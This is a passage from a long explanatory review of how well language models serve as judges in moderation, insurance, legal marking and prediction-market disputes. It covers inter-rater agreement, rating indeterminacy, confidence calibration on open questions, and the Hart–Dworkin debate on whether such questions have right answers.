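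That study tested only Chinese companies' models, and its sentences are much simpler than real posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 real or realistic posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. It tested four general models and four built for moderation, some of which follow their own built-in policies. None reliably matched the judgment of annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts, as it did with the sentences about women.

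*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) makes the widest comparison by group. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and had seven systems score each sentence from 0 to 1 for how hateful it was. For hateful sentences about Christians, the average score ranged from 0.59 for GPT-4o to 0.97 for Mistral's moderation service. For the same sentences about "woke people", it ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 for Mistral's.

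Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, and the specialised services apply their makers' definitions. The experiment therefore held the sentences fixed but not the rule. Anyone writing a policy would have to decide whether "woke people" are a protected group, and much of the spread may come from the lack of a written policy. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because each company sets its own cut-off. Mistral's service seemed to flag sentences above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40.

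### Stricter judges and different readings

Two judges can disagree because one applies a stricter threshold throughout or because they rank the cases differently. Different rankings usually mean that the judges read the rule differently or that one of them is making mistakes. Adjusting the threshold can correct a difference in strictness, but it can't remove a difference in how the judges read the rule.

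The direction of the disagreements between two judges helps to show whether they differ only in strictness. If they do, the stricter judge flags every case that the lenient one flags, and more. Any case that only the lenient judge flags must have another explanation.

The flag rates and agreement rates published for the Model Spec study are enough to calculate how many answers only one judge in each pair flagged.

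| Pair of judges | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Claude was the strictest judge overall, which explains part of the disagreement. But the difference in strictness alone would have made Claude and o3 disagree on 12.6 percent of the answers, and they disagreed on 32.5 percent. Gemini and o3 were almost equally strict and still disagreed on 23 percent. Random variation between runs probably explains some of this, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it, because identical reruns in Weng and colleagues' tests changed at most about 7 percent of a judge's verdicts. Together with the homeschooling and loan examples, these results make the Model Spec study good evidence that the models read the rules differently.

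The two versions of Claude in the Kleros experiment look much more like a case of different thresholds, since ten of the eleven changes favoured the company. If the versions had been equally inclined towards customers, a split that lopsided would have happened about once in 85 tries. But the difference in threshold came from a difference in how they interpreted the burden of proof. That rule sets how much evidence a claimant needs, so a model that interprets it more strictly will be stricter on nearly every claim.

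The published totals don't show whether ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the consumer on the same claims. If ChatGPT's three rulings for the consumer were all among Claude's 14, ChatGPT was simply stricter. If none were, the two models agreed on 82 claims and their kappa is slightly below zero.

The multilingual study has examples of both. Haiku seems to apply a much lower threshold for calling advice "unsafe", again because of how it reads the rule, which is that models should not give such advice at all. Disagreement about cultural sensitivity looks more like a difference of reading, because the judges' explanations use the term in several senses. The evidence for that is weaker, since the study mostly reports agreement for all six judges together.

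Chou and colleagues' results for intolerance and threats are consistent with the models having different thresholds for flagging a post. The models hardly ever flagged posts that broke no rules, and they differed mainly in how many violations they failed to flag.

Majumdar and colleagues' results do not fit that pattern. On the random posts, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged about one and a half times as many posts as Gemini 3.5 Flash but caught slightly fewer violations. A stricter judge that ranked the posts in the same order would have caught at least as many. The gap was wider between Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4, the general model it is based on. Meta trained Llama Guard to detect unsafe content under a fixed list of harms. Under Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard flagged 7.5 percent of the random posts and caught half of the violations, while Llama 4 flagged 6.7 percent and caught 83 percent. Llama Guard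 also flagged more than 4 percent of a set of posts from verified organisations in which the researchers had found no violations. Those flags look like errors rather than a different reading of the policy.

General leniency can't explain Hy4's misses on women either, because the model flagged the same sentences when they were about the other groups. Lowering its cut-off might catch more of the sentences about women, but it would presumably also flag more harmless sentences about all seven groups.

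Models differ most clearly in how they read sentences that Fasching and Lelkes wrote to be positive. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists an average score above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's service gave the positive sentences 0.02 and the hateful ones 0.42. Going by these averages, any cut-off between 0.02 and 0.42 would let OpenAI's service flag the hateful sentences and pass the positive ones, but no cut-off would let Mistral's do the same. Mistral's service seems to react mainly to the group a sentence mentions, and OpenAI's to what the sentence says about the group.

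## Comparison with human panels that are themselves divided

To compare a model judge with people, researchers usually ask several people to judge each case, combine their answers into a "gold label" (typically the majority verdict or the median mark), and count how often the model matches it. GPT-4's 83 percent match with people on the insurance claims was measured this way, and the human jurors in the Kleros claims also produced one ruling per claim.

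A gold label doesn't record how the panel divided. If five people split 3 to 2 over a post, the label is the same as if all five had agreed, and a model that agrees with the minority scores no better than one that ignored the rule. The model can then lose a point for a defensible verdict, as it can when it is scored against a reference ruling on an indeterminate case.

### What a forced choice leaves out

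In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in tasks where raters check AI answers for qualities such as toxicity or factual consistency. They call it rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked options a response set.

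A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. A forced choice therefore can't record everything a rater thinks. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three things that shape the answers a panel gives to one case:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ, which the researcher wants to know, lists the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought. E gives the probabilities that a rater with one response set reports another by mistake, for example through inattention. F gives the probabilities of picking each option from a given response set when the form allows only one. O is the resulting share of raters who picked each option, and in most studies it is all the researcher sees.

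If nobody makes mistakes, the equation for a yes-or-no question reduces to:

share answering yes = share accepting only yes + f × share accepting both

where f is the probability that a rater who accepts both answers picks yes.

Suppose 55 of 100 raters call a post a violation. Perhaps 55 think the rule clearly forbids it and 45 think it clearly doesn't. Perhaps all 100 think the rule permits either verdict, and 55 happened to pick "violation". Or perhaps 40 accept only "violation", 30 accept only "no violation", and the other 30 accept both and split evenly. All three panels would give the same forced-choice results, as would many other combinations of views.

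The equation assumes that everyone who accepts both answers to a case is equally likely to pick yes. This may not hold for real panels, since some people give the benefit of the doubt to the person who wrote the post and others to the person who complained. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Two judges in opposite orders

The lost information can change which of two judges looks better. In an invented example with ten posts, everyone on the panel accepts only one verdict on six. On the other four, everyone thinks both verdicts are defensible but picks "no violation" when forced to choose.

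| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the six clear posts | 5 | 6 |
| Choice on the four open posts, if forced | No violation | Violation |
| Verdicts accepted on the four open posts | Only "no violation" | Both |
| Matches with the panel's forced choices | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Matches with the panel's response sets | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Judge A scores much higher under forced choice, even though it made the only real mistake and did not identify four posts as open. Judge B assessed every post as the panel did, but lost four points because it breaks ties the other way.

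Guerdan and colleagues recommend a finer measure than counting exact matches. For each verdict, they subtract the share of people who accept it from the corresponding figure for the judge and square the difference, then add the squares. On an open post, the panel's figures for "violation" and "no violation" are 1 and 1 and Judge A's are 0 and 1, for an error of 1. On the clear post that Judge A got wrong, both figures are off by 1, for an error of 2. Judge A's average error over the ten posts is (4 × 1 + 2) / 10, or 0.6, and Judge B's is 0.

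Whether Judge B is the better judge depends on what the platform uses it for. A platform that must keep or remove every post and wants to match its moderators' decisions should prefer Judge A, which reproduces nine of their ten. But a platform that wants to remove any post that most people could reasonably call a violation should prefer Judge B, because that policy requires removing the four open posts. Guerdan and colleagues assume the second kind of policy, and their results depend on it.

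### How much the choice of method mattered

The published paper covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets.

The earlier version, which tested eight models from about 2023 and 2024, explains why in more detail. The researchers put each question to each model in both formats, ten times per case, and found that models differ widely in how they break ties. For example, when a model had rated a summary "not fluent", the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10 to 53 percent across models. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked as the best judge on one of the forced-choice measures, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have made that estimate 28 percentage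 points worse.

The 31 percent is less impressive than it sounds, partly because it is the largest gap rather than a typical one. It also depends on simulated data. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated people's response sets by assuming various probabilities that a person who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of those probabilities from the models. They also defined good performance in terms of response sets, so it is not surprising that comparing response sets found the best performers. The experiments do establish that models break ties differently from one another, which is enough to make forced-choice rankings unreliable when many cases are open. Nobody has yet measured how much people's tie-breaking differs from the models'.

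The measurement would need few cases. In the simulations, rating 100 cases in both formats was enough to correct the forced-choice data for a whole task almost completely. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by adding a "maybe" option, with a clear instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

### Software ratings sorted by human agreement

Several studies have reported that models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, or better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses three such comparisons from software engineering to see whether this holds for the cases that divide people. The raters in those comparisons judged quality and did not apply a written rule, but words like "adequate" and "concise" are open to interpretation, much as "suit" is.

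The first dataset has 1,163 short summaries of computer code, each marked by three people for adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The second has 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change to a program. Six people marked how well each message explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine students marked 124 pieces of Java code for readability. For each dataset, the researchers used the model that the original study had found to be the best judge: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large respectively.

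They then sorted the cases by how closely the human marks agreed. For commit messages, a case counted as high consensus if all six marks were the same, partial if they differed by at most one point on the five-point scale, and low if they differed by two or more. Between 45 and 50 percent of the commit messages were in the low group, compared with 3 to 12 percent of the code summaries and 7 percent of the Java code.

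The original studies measured the model against the panel's median mark, which smooths out individual quirks, but measured people against one another's individual marks. He, Shan and colleagues added a fairer comparison by removing one person at a time from the panel and measuring that person against the median of the rest. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of their results, where "contested" means the low-consensus group.

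| Task | Cases | Model with the panel's median | People with one another | One person with the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, why | All | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, why | Contested | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Commit messages, what | All | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, what | Contested | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Python summaries, adequacy | All | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
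| Python summaries, adequacy | Contested | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Java readability | All | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On contested messages, GPT-4 does about as well as a person at judging the explanation of why a change was made. It scored 0.63 against 0.40 for people, but a fairer baseline is 0.57, and its lead over that could be chance. When the researchers instead compared GPT-4 with individual people, it had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07. It does clearly worse on the other criterion, whether a message says what changed.

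With the fairer baseline, GPT-4-turbo still led on the contested summaries, where its agreement was 0.41 and people's was at chance level. This lead comes from how the summaries were selected. A summary counts as contested when three people all give it different marks, such as 2, 3 and 5, so no two of them can agree on it. An outsider who gives that summary a 3 matches the median exactly, without necessarily understanding it better than they did.

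To test this explanation, He, Shan and colleagues held out one of the three human raters, called a summary contested if the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as if they were the model. The held-out rater had a lead over the panel of 0.39 on the Python summaries and 0.48 on the Java ones. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.30 and 0.26. Since a human rater can get a larger lead in the same way, the model's lead is not evidence of better judgment.

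A model that disagrees with a unanimous panel has probably made a mistake, so uncontested cases are more informative about errors. On the summaries that all three people gave the same mark for adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. The human alpha on these summaries is 1.00 because they were selected for agreement, which makes it too high a standard. For the commit messages, the researchers therefore selected the cases on which five people agreed and scored the sixth person on them. That person reached 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why, and GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both.

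The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not close the gap. Their alphas on the explanations of why were 0.60 to 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. They probably understand commit messages at least as well as a model from 2023, but the comparison favoured the older models. The original studies had picked those models because they scored highest on these same cases, and the newer models received the prompts that had worked best for the older ones. The result is still a warning that a more capable model doesn't automatically mark the way a particular panel does.

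He, Shan and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 is random marking and 1 is as close to individual people as they are to one another. Each case is weighted by how much more closely people agree with one another than a random marker would agree with them. If three people give 1, 3 and 5, they are further apart than random marks would be from theirs, so the case gets no weight. The contested half of the commit messages gets only 17 percent of the weight on the question of why. This weighting is sensible for ranking judges of ordinary work, but a company would learn little from the score about how a model handles contested cases. The researchers recommend reporting the contested group separately and keeping people in charge of it.

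### Fifteen bar-exam answers, 29 markers

Examiners for the Thai bar, the qualifying exam for lawyers, have an official rule to interpret, unlike software raters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) held a mock exam with three essay questions on partnership and company law. Forty-two students and practitioners took it, along with eight language models. The examiners did not know that the models' essays were written by machines.

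Each of the three examiners, A, B and C, marked one question for all 50 candidates. The researchers then chose five candidates and had all three examiners mark all 15 of their answers. Twenty-six language models marked the same 15 answers. The examiners and models had the same four documents: the question, the Bar Council's marking regulation, an official answer and the candidate's answer. The examiners worked separately and did not first agree on how to apply the regulation.

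Under the regulation, an answer's score depends on whether its conclusion is correct and how good its reasoning is. An answer with the correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 if its reasoning is unusable, 2 to 5 if there is some acceptable reasoning, 5 to 6 if the reasoning is acceptable, 7 to 8 if it is good, and 9 to 10 if it is very good. The regulation doesn't define these words further.

The gap showed in one answer to the second question. The candidate correctly concluded that a supplier could demand payment from a company for a refrigerator, despite a problem with the director's authority. The official answer rests on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith. The candidate discussed good faith but cited only Section 1023, which contains the general rule, and Section 66, on a company's purposes. Examiner A treated the missing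 citation as decisive and gave the answer 1 out of 10. Examiners B and C thought the analysis covered the substance of the missing section and gave the answer 7 and 8.

Two other answers had the same omission and divided the examiners in the same way. The table shows the marks for all three answers, including those given by the three models the researchers studied most closely and by GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model.

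| Answer | A | B | C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro named the missing section in their written reasons for all three answers. The disagreement was about whether reasoning without it is "unusable", which the regulation doesn't define precisely enough to settle. A's reading is defensible because naming the provision that decides a case is part of what a bar exam tests, although "unusable" seems harsh in everyday language for an essay that discusses the right principle. The disagreement also matters to candidates, who conventionally need 15 of the 30 marks to pass. The first candidate would have received six fewer marks if A had marked the second question instead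 of B.

Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for the three main models. Without the three contested answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Nearly all of the models' apparent advantage in reliability therefore comes from those three answers, on which they did not divide as the examiners did.

### How close the models came to each reading

Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified each of the 26 models by its average mark on the three contested answers. B and C, the majority, had given these answers between 6 and 8, while A had given them 1 to 2. Twenty-two models averaged at least 5, which the researchers count as in or near the majority's range. These 22 came from many companies and included large and small models. Three others averaged between 3 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with 2.33, came near A's range. No model reproduced A's reading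 on all three answers.

The evidence that the models did not share A's reading is stronger than the evidence that they agreed with B and C. That agreement is weaker than the figure of 22 suggests, since only 16 models had an average between 6 and 8. On the first answer, the three main models chose the tier for "acceptable" reasoning, which no examiner had chosen. Their marks of 5.5 and 6 are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, so a benchmark that used this average as its gold label would have given them a good score for a verdict that no examiner gave.

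A model can also give the majority's mark for a different reason. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the contested answers 7.5 to 8, close to the marks from B and C. B and C thought the reasoning was good, but Mini repeatedly wrote that it was wrong or incomplete and gave a high mark anyway because the conclusion was correct. This ignores half of the regulation, so it is a mistake under either reading. Claude Haiku 4.5's average puts it among the three models in the middle, but it gave only two different marks, 3.5 and 7.5, across all 15 answers.

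Nano comes closest to an exception. It gave two of the three contested answers marks of 1 and 0.5, and its written reasons cited the omission as a major error, as A had. But it gave the first answer 5.5, and its marks for the other answers had little in common with A's, so it may have been more erratic than strict.

Although the study used 26 models, its result rests on only three answers to one question, all with the same omission. Three examiners are also too few to show how common A's reading is. If only one examiner in 20 shared it, a panel of three would include at least one who did about one time in seven, and 26 independent raters would include none about a quarter of the time. The models aren't independent, though. When the researchers withheld the official answer, alpha among the three main models fell from 0.77 to 0.47, so a good part of their agreement came from having the same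 answer key. The study gives a clear example of models missing a defensible human reading, but little evidence of how often that happens.

It also shows how the usual way of choosing a judge can remove a minority reading. The researchers formed every possible panel of three from the three examiners and the three main models. Alpha was at most 0.49 for every panel that included A and at least 0.63 for the rest. An organisation that wanted consistent markers would drop A, and its data would then give no sign that the regulation had a gap. Choosing the model that best matches the panel's average has the same effect, because a model that shared A's reading would score badly. More capable models would not necessarily help. Eight of the 26 models had also sat the exam, with totals from 8 to 20 out of 30, and none of them marked the contested answers as A did.

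### A simulated war-crimes appeal

The Thai examiners disagreed about what a rule required. Human and model judges can also disagree about how much anything besides the rule should count. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Because only these two things varied, differences in verdicts between the versions show which of them influenced the judge.

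Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. In the earlier experiment, federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that the model was a formalist, a judge who applies the legal rule and disregards other considerations.

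Thirty-one judges is a small sample for four versions of a case. If they were spread evenly, each comparison was between groups of about 15 and 16, and the groups' rates of upholding the decision would have had to differ by roughly 35 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A sympathy effect visible in such a sample must have been large. The lack of a clear precedent effect is weaker evidence, because a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers could run the case on GPT-4o as often as they liked, but every run used the same model, and other models might behave differently.

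A Washington Post column, which the University of Chicago Law School excerpted in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, argued that the result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the model, and perhaps both. Mousicos (2025), in *Study*, a news report on the experiment, took the second view and said the model had an "empathy gap".

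The stricter judge can be defended on the grounds that the law and the alleged acts were the same whether or not the defendant was likeable. If the law settled the appeal, judges who decided differently for the sympathetic defendant were wrong in one of the two versions, just as a model is wrong in one case if it calls the same sentence hateful about one group and harmless about another. If the law allowed either outcome, each verdict was defensible on its own, but the pattern still means that something other than the law determined who won.

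The reply is that rules are incomplete and their authors expect judges to use discretion. A judge who notices that a rule would produce a harsh result may be responding to something the rule's authors would have cared about. Posner and Saran's own blog post, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), similarly concludes that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them, because human judgment has a value that AI by its nature cannot reproduce. Posner and Saran note that Claude wrote the post. In a later lecture, which the law school reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models are unlikely to replace judges soon.

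The reply is more persuasive for criminal appeals than for most of the work that companies want model judges to do. Traders on a prediction market bet on the published conditions, and few would accept a ruling that depended on which side seemed more deserving. Insurance is in between, because courts that read ambiguous terms against the insurer are applying a legal rule that itself favours the weaker party.

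The experiment can't show which of the two views is right, because it measures what influenced the verdicts, not whether they were just. GPT-4o would lose points for ignoring sympathy on a benchmark that used the federal judges' decisions as its gold labels, but would score highly on one that used the law students' decisions on the same case.

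## Whether a confident verdict can hide an open question

A single verdict from a model or a panel's majority doesn't show whether the case was close. But a model can also return a confidence figure, and a low one could at least warn people that the case might be open. Whether it does depends on what the figure measures, and researchers use "confidence" for at least four different measurements.

### Four measurements called confidence

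Token probability measures how likely a model is to produce one word rather than another. It can depend on the form of the question as much as on the case. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked models to judge, with a "yes" or "no", whether a response to a user was good, and found that the probability of "yes" was mostly close to 0 or 1. For a model like that, a probability of 0.97 is routine and doesn't mean the case is unusually clear.

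Stated confidence is a number the model writes alongside its verdict. In Kota's market test, it helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones when the models agreed. But a prompt may not specify which claim the number applies to. In the Strategy bitcoin market, a model that had read Polymarket's note could have been 99 percent sure the market would pay "No" while still thinking the original rule left the question open.

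Running a model repeatedly on the same question shows how much its verdict depends on chance. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models score the same answers ten times each on a numerical scale. The most consistent models gave their most common score 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50 percent.

Stability is also misleading when a question has more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives an example of a model that names different correct answers from run to run. Its accuracy does not fall, but its estimated confidence drops to 0.3. For the same reason, a judge would look unreliable if it alternated between two defensible verdicts and certain if it always chose the same one.

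Models can agree on a verdict because they share habits, not only because they share insights. They can also reach the same verdict from different readings of the rule. The three "No" answers in the Taylor Swift market, for example, came from two different readings. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that when different readings of a question lead to the same answer, they can hide an ambiguity.

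All four figures describe the models. They can all be high when the rule is open, because the models tend to read it the same way, and low when the rule is clear but a fact is missing.

### Calibration without a correct answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Checking this requires a correct answer for each case, and an open case, unlike a football bet, may not have one.

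Suppose 100 competent readers judge whether a home insurance policy covers a slow leak, and they split 52 to 48 in favour of "yes". A model answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.97. It picked the majority verdict, so most benchmarks would count it as right. But as an estimate of how the readers divided, 0.97 is 45 percentage points too high.

The choice of answer key also determines whether a highly confident model appears better or worse calibrated than a cautious one. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the key is the majority verdict, the model's score is (1 − 0.97)², or 0.0009. A model that had said 0.52, the majority's share of the panel, would score (1 − 0.52)², or 0.23. If the key is instead the verdict of one reader picked at random, the confident model can expect a score of 0.52 × 0.03² +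 0.48 × 0.97², or 0.45, and the cautious model 0.25.

The 0.97 would be too high even if it forecast only which answer the majority would give. If all competent readers split 52 to 48 for "yes", a fresh panel of 100 would produce a majority for "no" about three times in ten.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement directly, so it needs no correct answer. If x is the average verdict on a case, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the disagreement score is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an even split. The panel above scores 4 × 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.998. If the model's 0.97 is used as the average verdict, the score is only 0.12.

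They also divide the score into two parts, one from individual indecision and one from differences between people. Each person answers whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it, and someone who says "no" to both counts as undecided, with a verdict of 0.5. If everyone is undecided, the score is 1, all of it from indecision. If half the people are sure of "yes" and half are sure of "no", the score is also 1, all of it from differences between people. One model's probability of 0.5 can't distinguish these two panels, although the first may only need a clearer description of the case and the second probably disagrees about what the rule means.

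### The argument about ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that a confident answer to an open question can do harm even if nobody could call it wrong. Their premises are that the question has several legitimate answers, because a word in it has several meanings or a fuzzy boundary, and that the model gives only one of these answers, in a form that hides that there was a choice, such as confident prose or a bare label. They conclude that the model has bypassed the people who would otherwise have argued over the meaning and had to justify their decision.

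The paper lists nine risks. People may stop thinking the question through, lose the skill of doing so, and lose control over what terms mean to the companies that build and deploy models. The model's answer can hide other readings and borderline cases, and it can replace the user's values with the model's while looking neutral. Across society, an early reading can harden into the default, every model can adopt the same reading, people can lose a shared or usefully vague meaning, and they can become less tolerant of open questions. The evidence for these risks is uneven. For the loss of tolerance, the paper cites as its example popular articles warning that it might happen.

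One legal example is Judge Newsom's question about whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping". The word can mean improving the look of land, maintaining plants or altering the surroundings in general. A chatbot answered "yes" without weighing these readings. In another example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that depict "sex acts", because a state law had banned such books. A "yes" or "no" answer about the Bible hides the fact that it is a borderline case.

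Their rubric example is OpenAI's test for political bias, in which a model judge scores ChatGPT's answers. The rubric uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions would apply differently. To give a score, the judge has to apply some view of what is legitimate. Fuller definitions would rule out some of the possible meanings, but some answers would still fall on the boundary.

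The trampoline example supports the first two premises better than the third, because Newsom described his queries in a signed public opinion that critics could examine. The library screening fits the whole argument better, since a list of flagged titles includes no reasons that a parent or librarian could challenge.

The argument is also hard to test by comparing models. Although He and colleagues treated disagreement among their five judges as a problem to reduce, Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable moral views differ. They add that agreement might be more troubling, because it would create a false consensus. If both agreement and disagreement fit the argument, neither is evidence for it. The first premise needs other support, such as a panel of people who know the rule and the facts and still disagree.

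### Three replies

The most obvious reply is that a judge has to decide anyway, which answers any objection to the second premise but doesn't justify hiding the choice. A market must pay someone, an insurer must pay a claim or refuse it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. But a judge can settle a case and still disclose that it was close. When courts apply the principle that ambiguous insurance terms are read against the insurer, for example, they first have to find the term ambiguous.

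Human rulings also hide doubt. A jury returns a verdict without giving reasons, and a moderator who removes a post may only pick a label from a menu. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that models are different because they are cheap enough to use everywhere, because people tend to treat their output as final, and because human institutions have named decision-makers, reasons and appeals. This argument is convincing for appeal courts, which publish dissents, but much less so for content moderation, where a model may replace a hurried worker who follows unpublished guidelines. Even published votes can understate doubt. UMA's votes may, for example, because its token holders have a reason to vote with the majority.

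A third reply is that the parties may care more about a predictable answer than about the best one. A proposal described on a16z crypto, the website of an investor in crypto companies, would fix the model and its prompt when a prediction market opens, so that traders know which model will judge before they bet. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties to a contract could name a model in a "Choice of Model" clause. If both sides have freely accepted a model as judge, its reading arguably becomes part of their deal, and it matters less that another reading was possible.

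This is the strongest reply when applied to professional traders and companies that negotiate with each other, but it is weak for a policyholder or a social media user, who has to accept whatever judge the company picked. It also assumes that the judge is predictable, and a model isn't predictable if moving a clause changes its verdict.

Arbel and Hoffman also dispute the first premise. They argue that true gaps in contracts are rarer than scholars think, because the rest of the document usually indicates what the parties would have agreed.

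### Hart and Dworkin on whether open questions exist

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rule can leave a case undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known argument that it can. He argued that general words have an "open texture", meaning a core of clear cases surrounded by uncertain ones. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or a toy car.

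Hart thought that better drafting could not eliminate this problem, for two reasons. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want to happen in cases they didn't foresee. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted quiet, but may never have considered whether quiet is worth more than children's enjoyment of an electric toy car. When such a case arises, Hart said, the judge has to make a choice that the law did not make, though it should be a reasoned one.

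The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed, most fully in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and *Law's Empire* (1986). He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that even a hard case almost always has a right answer, which follows from the interpretation that best fits past decisions and best justifies them morally. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who could work it out. He held that a right answer can exist even if real judges fail to find it or agree on it.

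One of Dworkin's examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. A man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Two judges dissented, and Dworkin thought they had misunderstood the law. Hart replied, in a postscript published after his death, that principles can also conflict or fail to settle a case, and that judges then have to make new law.

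Hart and Dworkin would interpret the panel's 52 to 48 split differently. Hart could take it as a sign that the case lies outside the rule's clear core. Dworkin could say that about half of the panel was mistaken, and that counting votes can't show which half. He could accept that a thoughtful person could argue for either verdict and still hold that only one is correct. Experiments on models or people can't settle whether such a case has a single correct verdict.

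Hart's view seems to fit prediction markets and content policies better than Dworkin's, which relies on a long record of decisions and principles. A judge of the Zelensky market had little more than a few lines of rules and one earlier ruling. In insurance, where courts have interpreted similar terms for generations, it is more plausible that a hard case has a right answer. But on either view, a confidence of 0.97 is a poor substitute for reasons, because the judge needs to show why its interpretation is the best one, if Dworkin is right, or justify a choice, if Hart is.

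Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressly set this debate aside. They note only that even judges who rely strictly on the text mostly accept that the legal materials sometimes do not determine the result.

### Whether models recognise an open question

When Dong and colleagues asked a model to rate how ambiguous a policy was, its ratings were only weakly related to how much people had disagreed about what the policy permitted. Telling the model to imagine how people with different views would apply the policy did not help much. The study used 20 versions of a university speech policy and 20 real campus controversies. A politically balanced group of American adults, 30 per policy, judged whether each policy permitted each case.

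Simulating the disagreement worked better. One model invented stakeholders with opposing interests, such as a student activist and a university administrator, and a second model judged every case from each stakeholder's point of view. The resulting ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is a moderate result for 20 policies on one subject, so simulated readers can't yet replace real ones.

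Dong and colleagues also built a set of policies that looked more or less ambiguous than they were. Some, for example, used decisive-sounding wording but left the readers divided. The direct ratings ranked the set in almost exactly the wrong order. The researchers designed the set to cause this failure, so the result shows that confident wording can mislead a model, but not how often it does.

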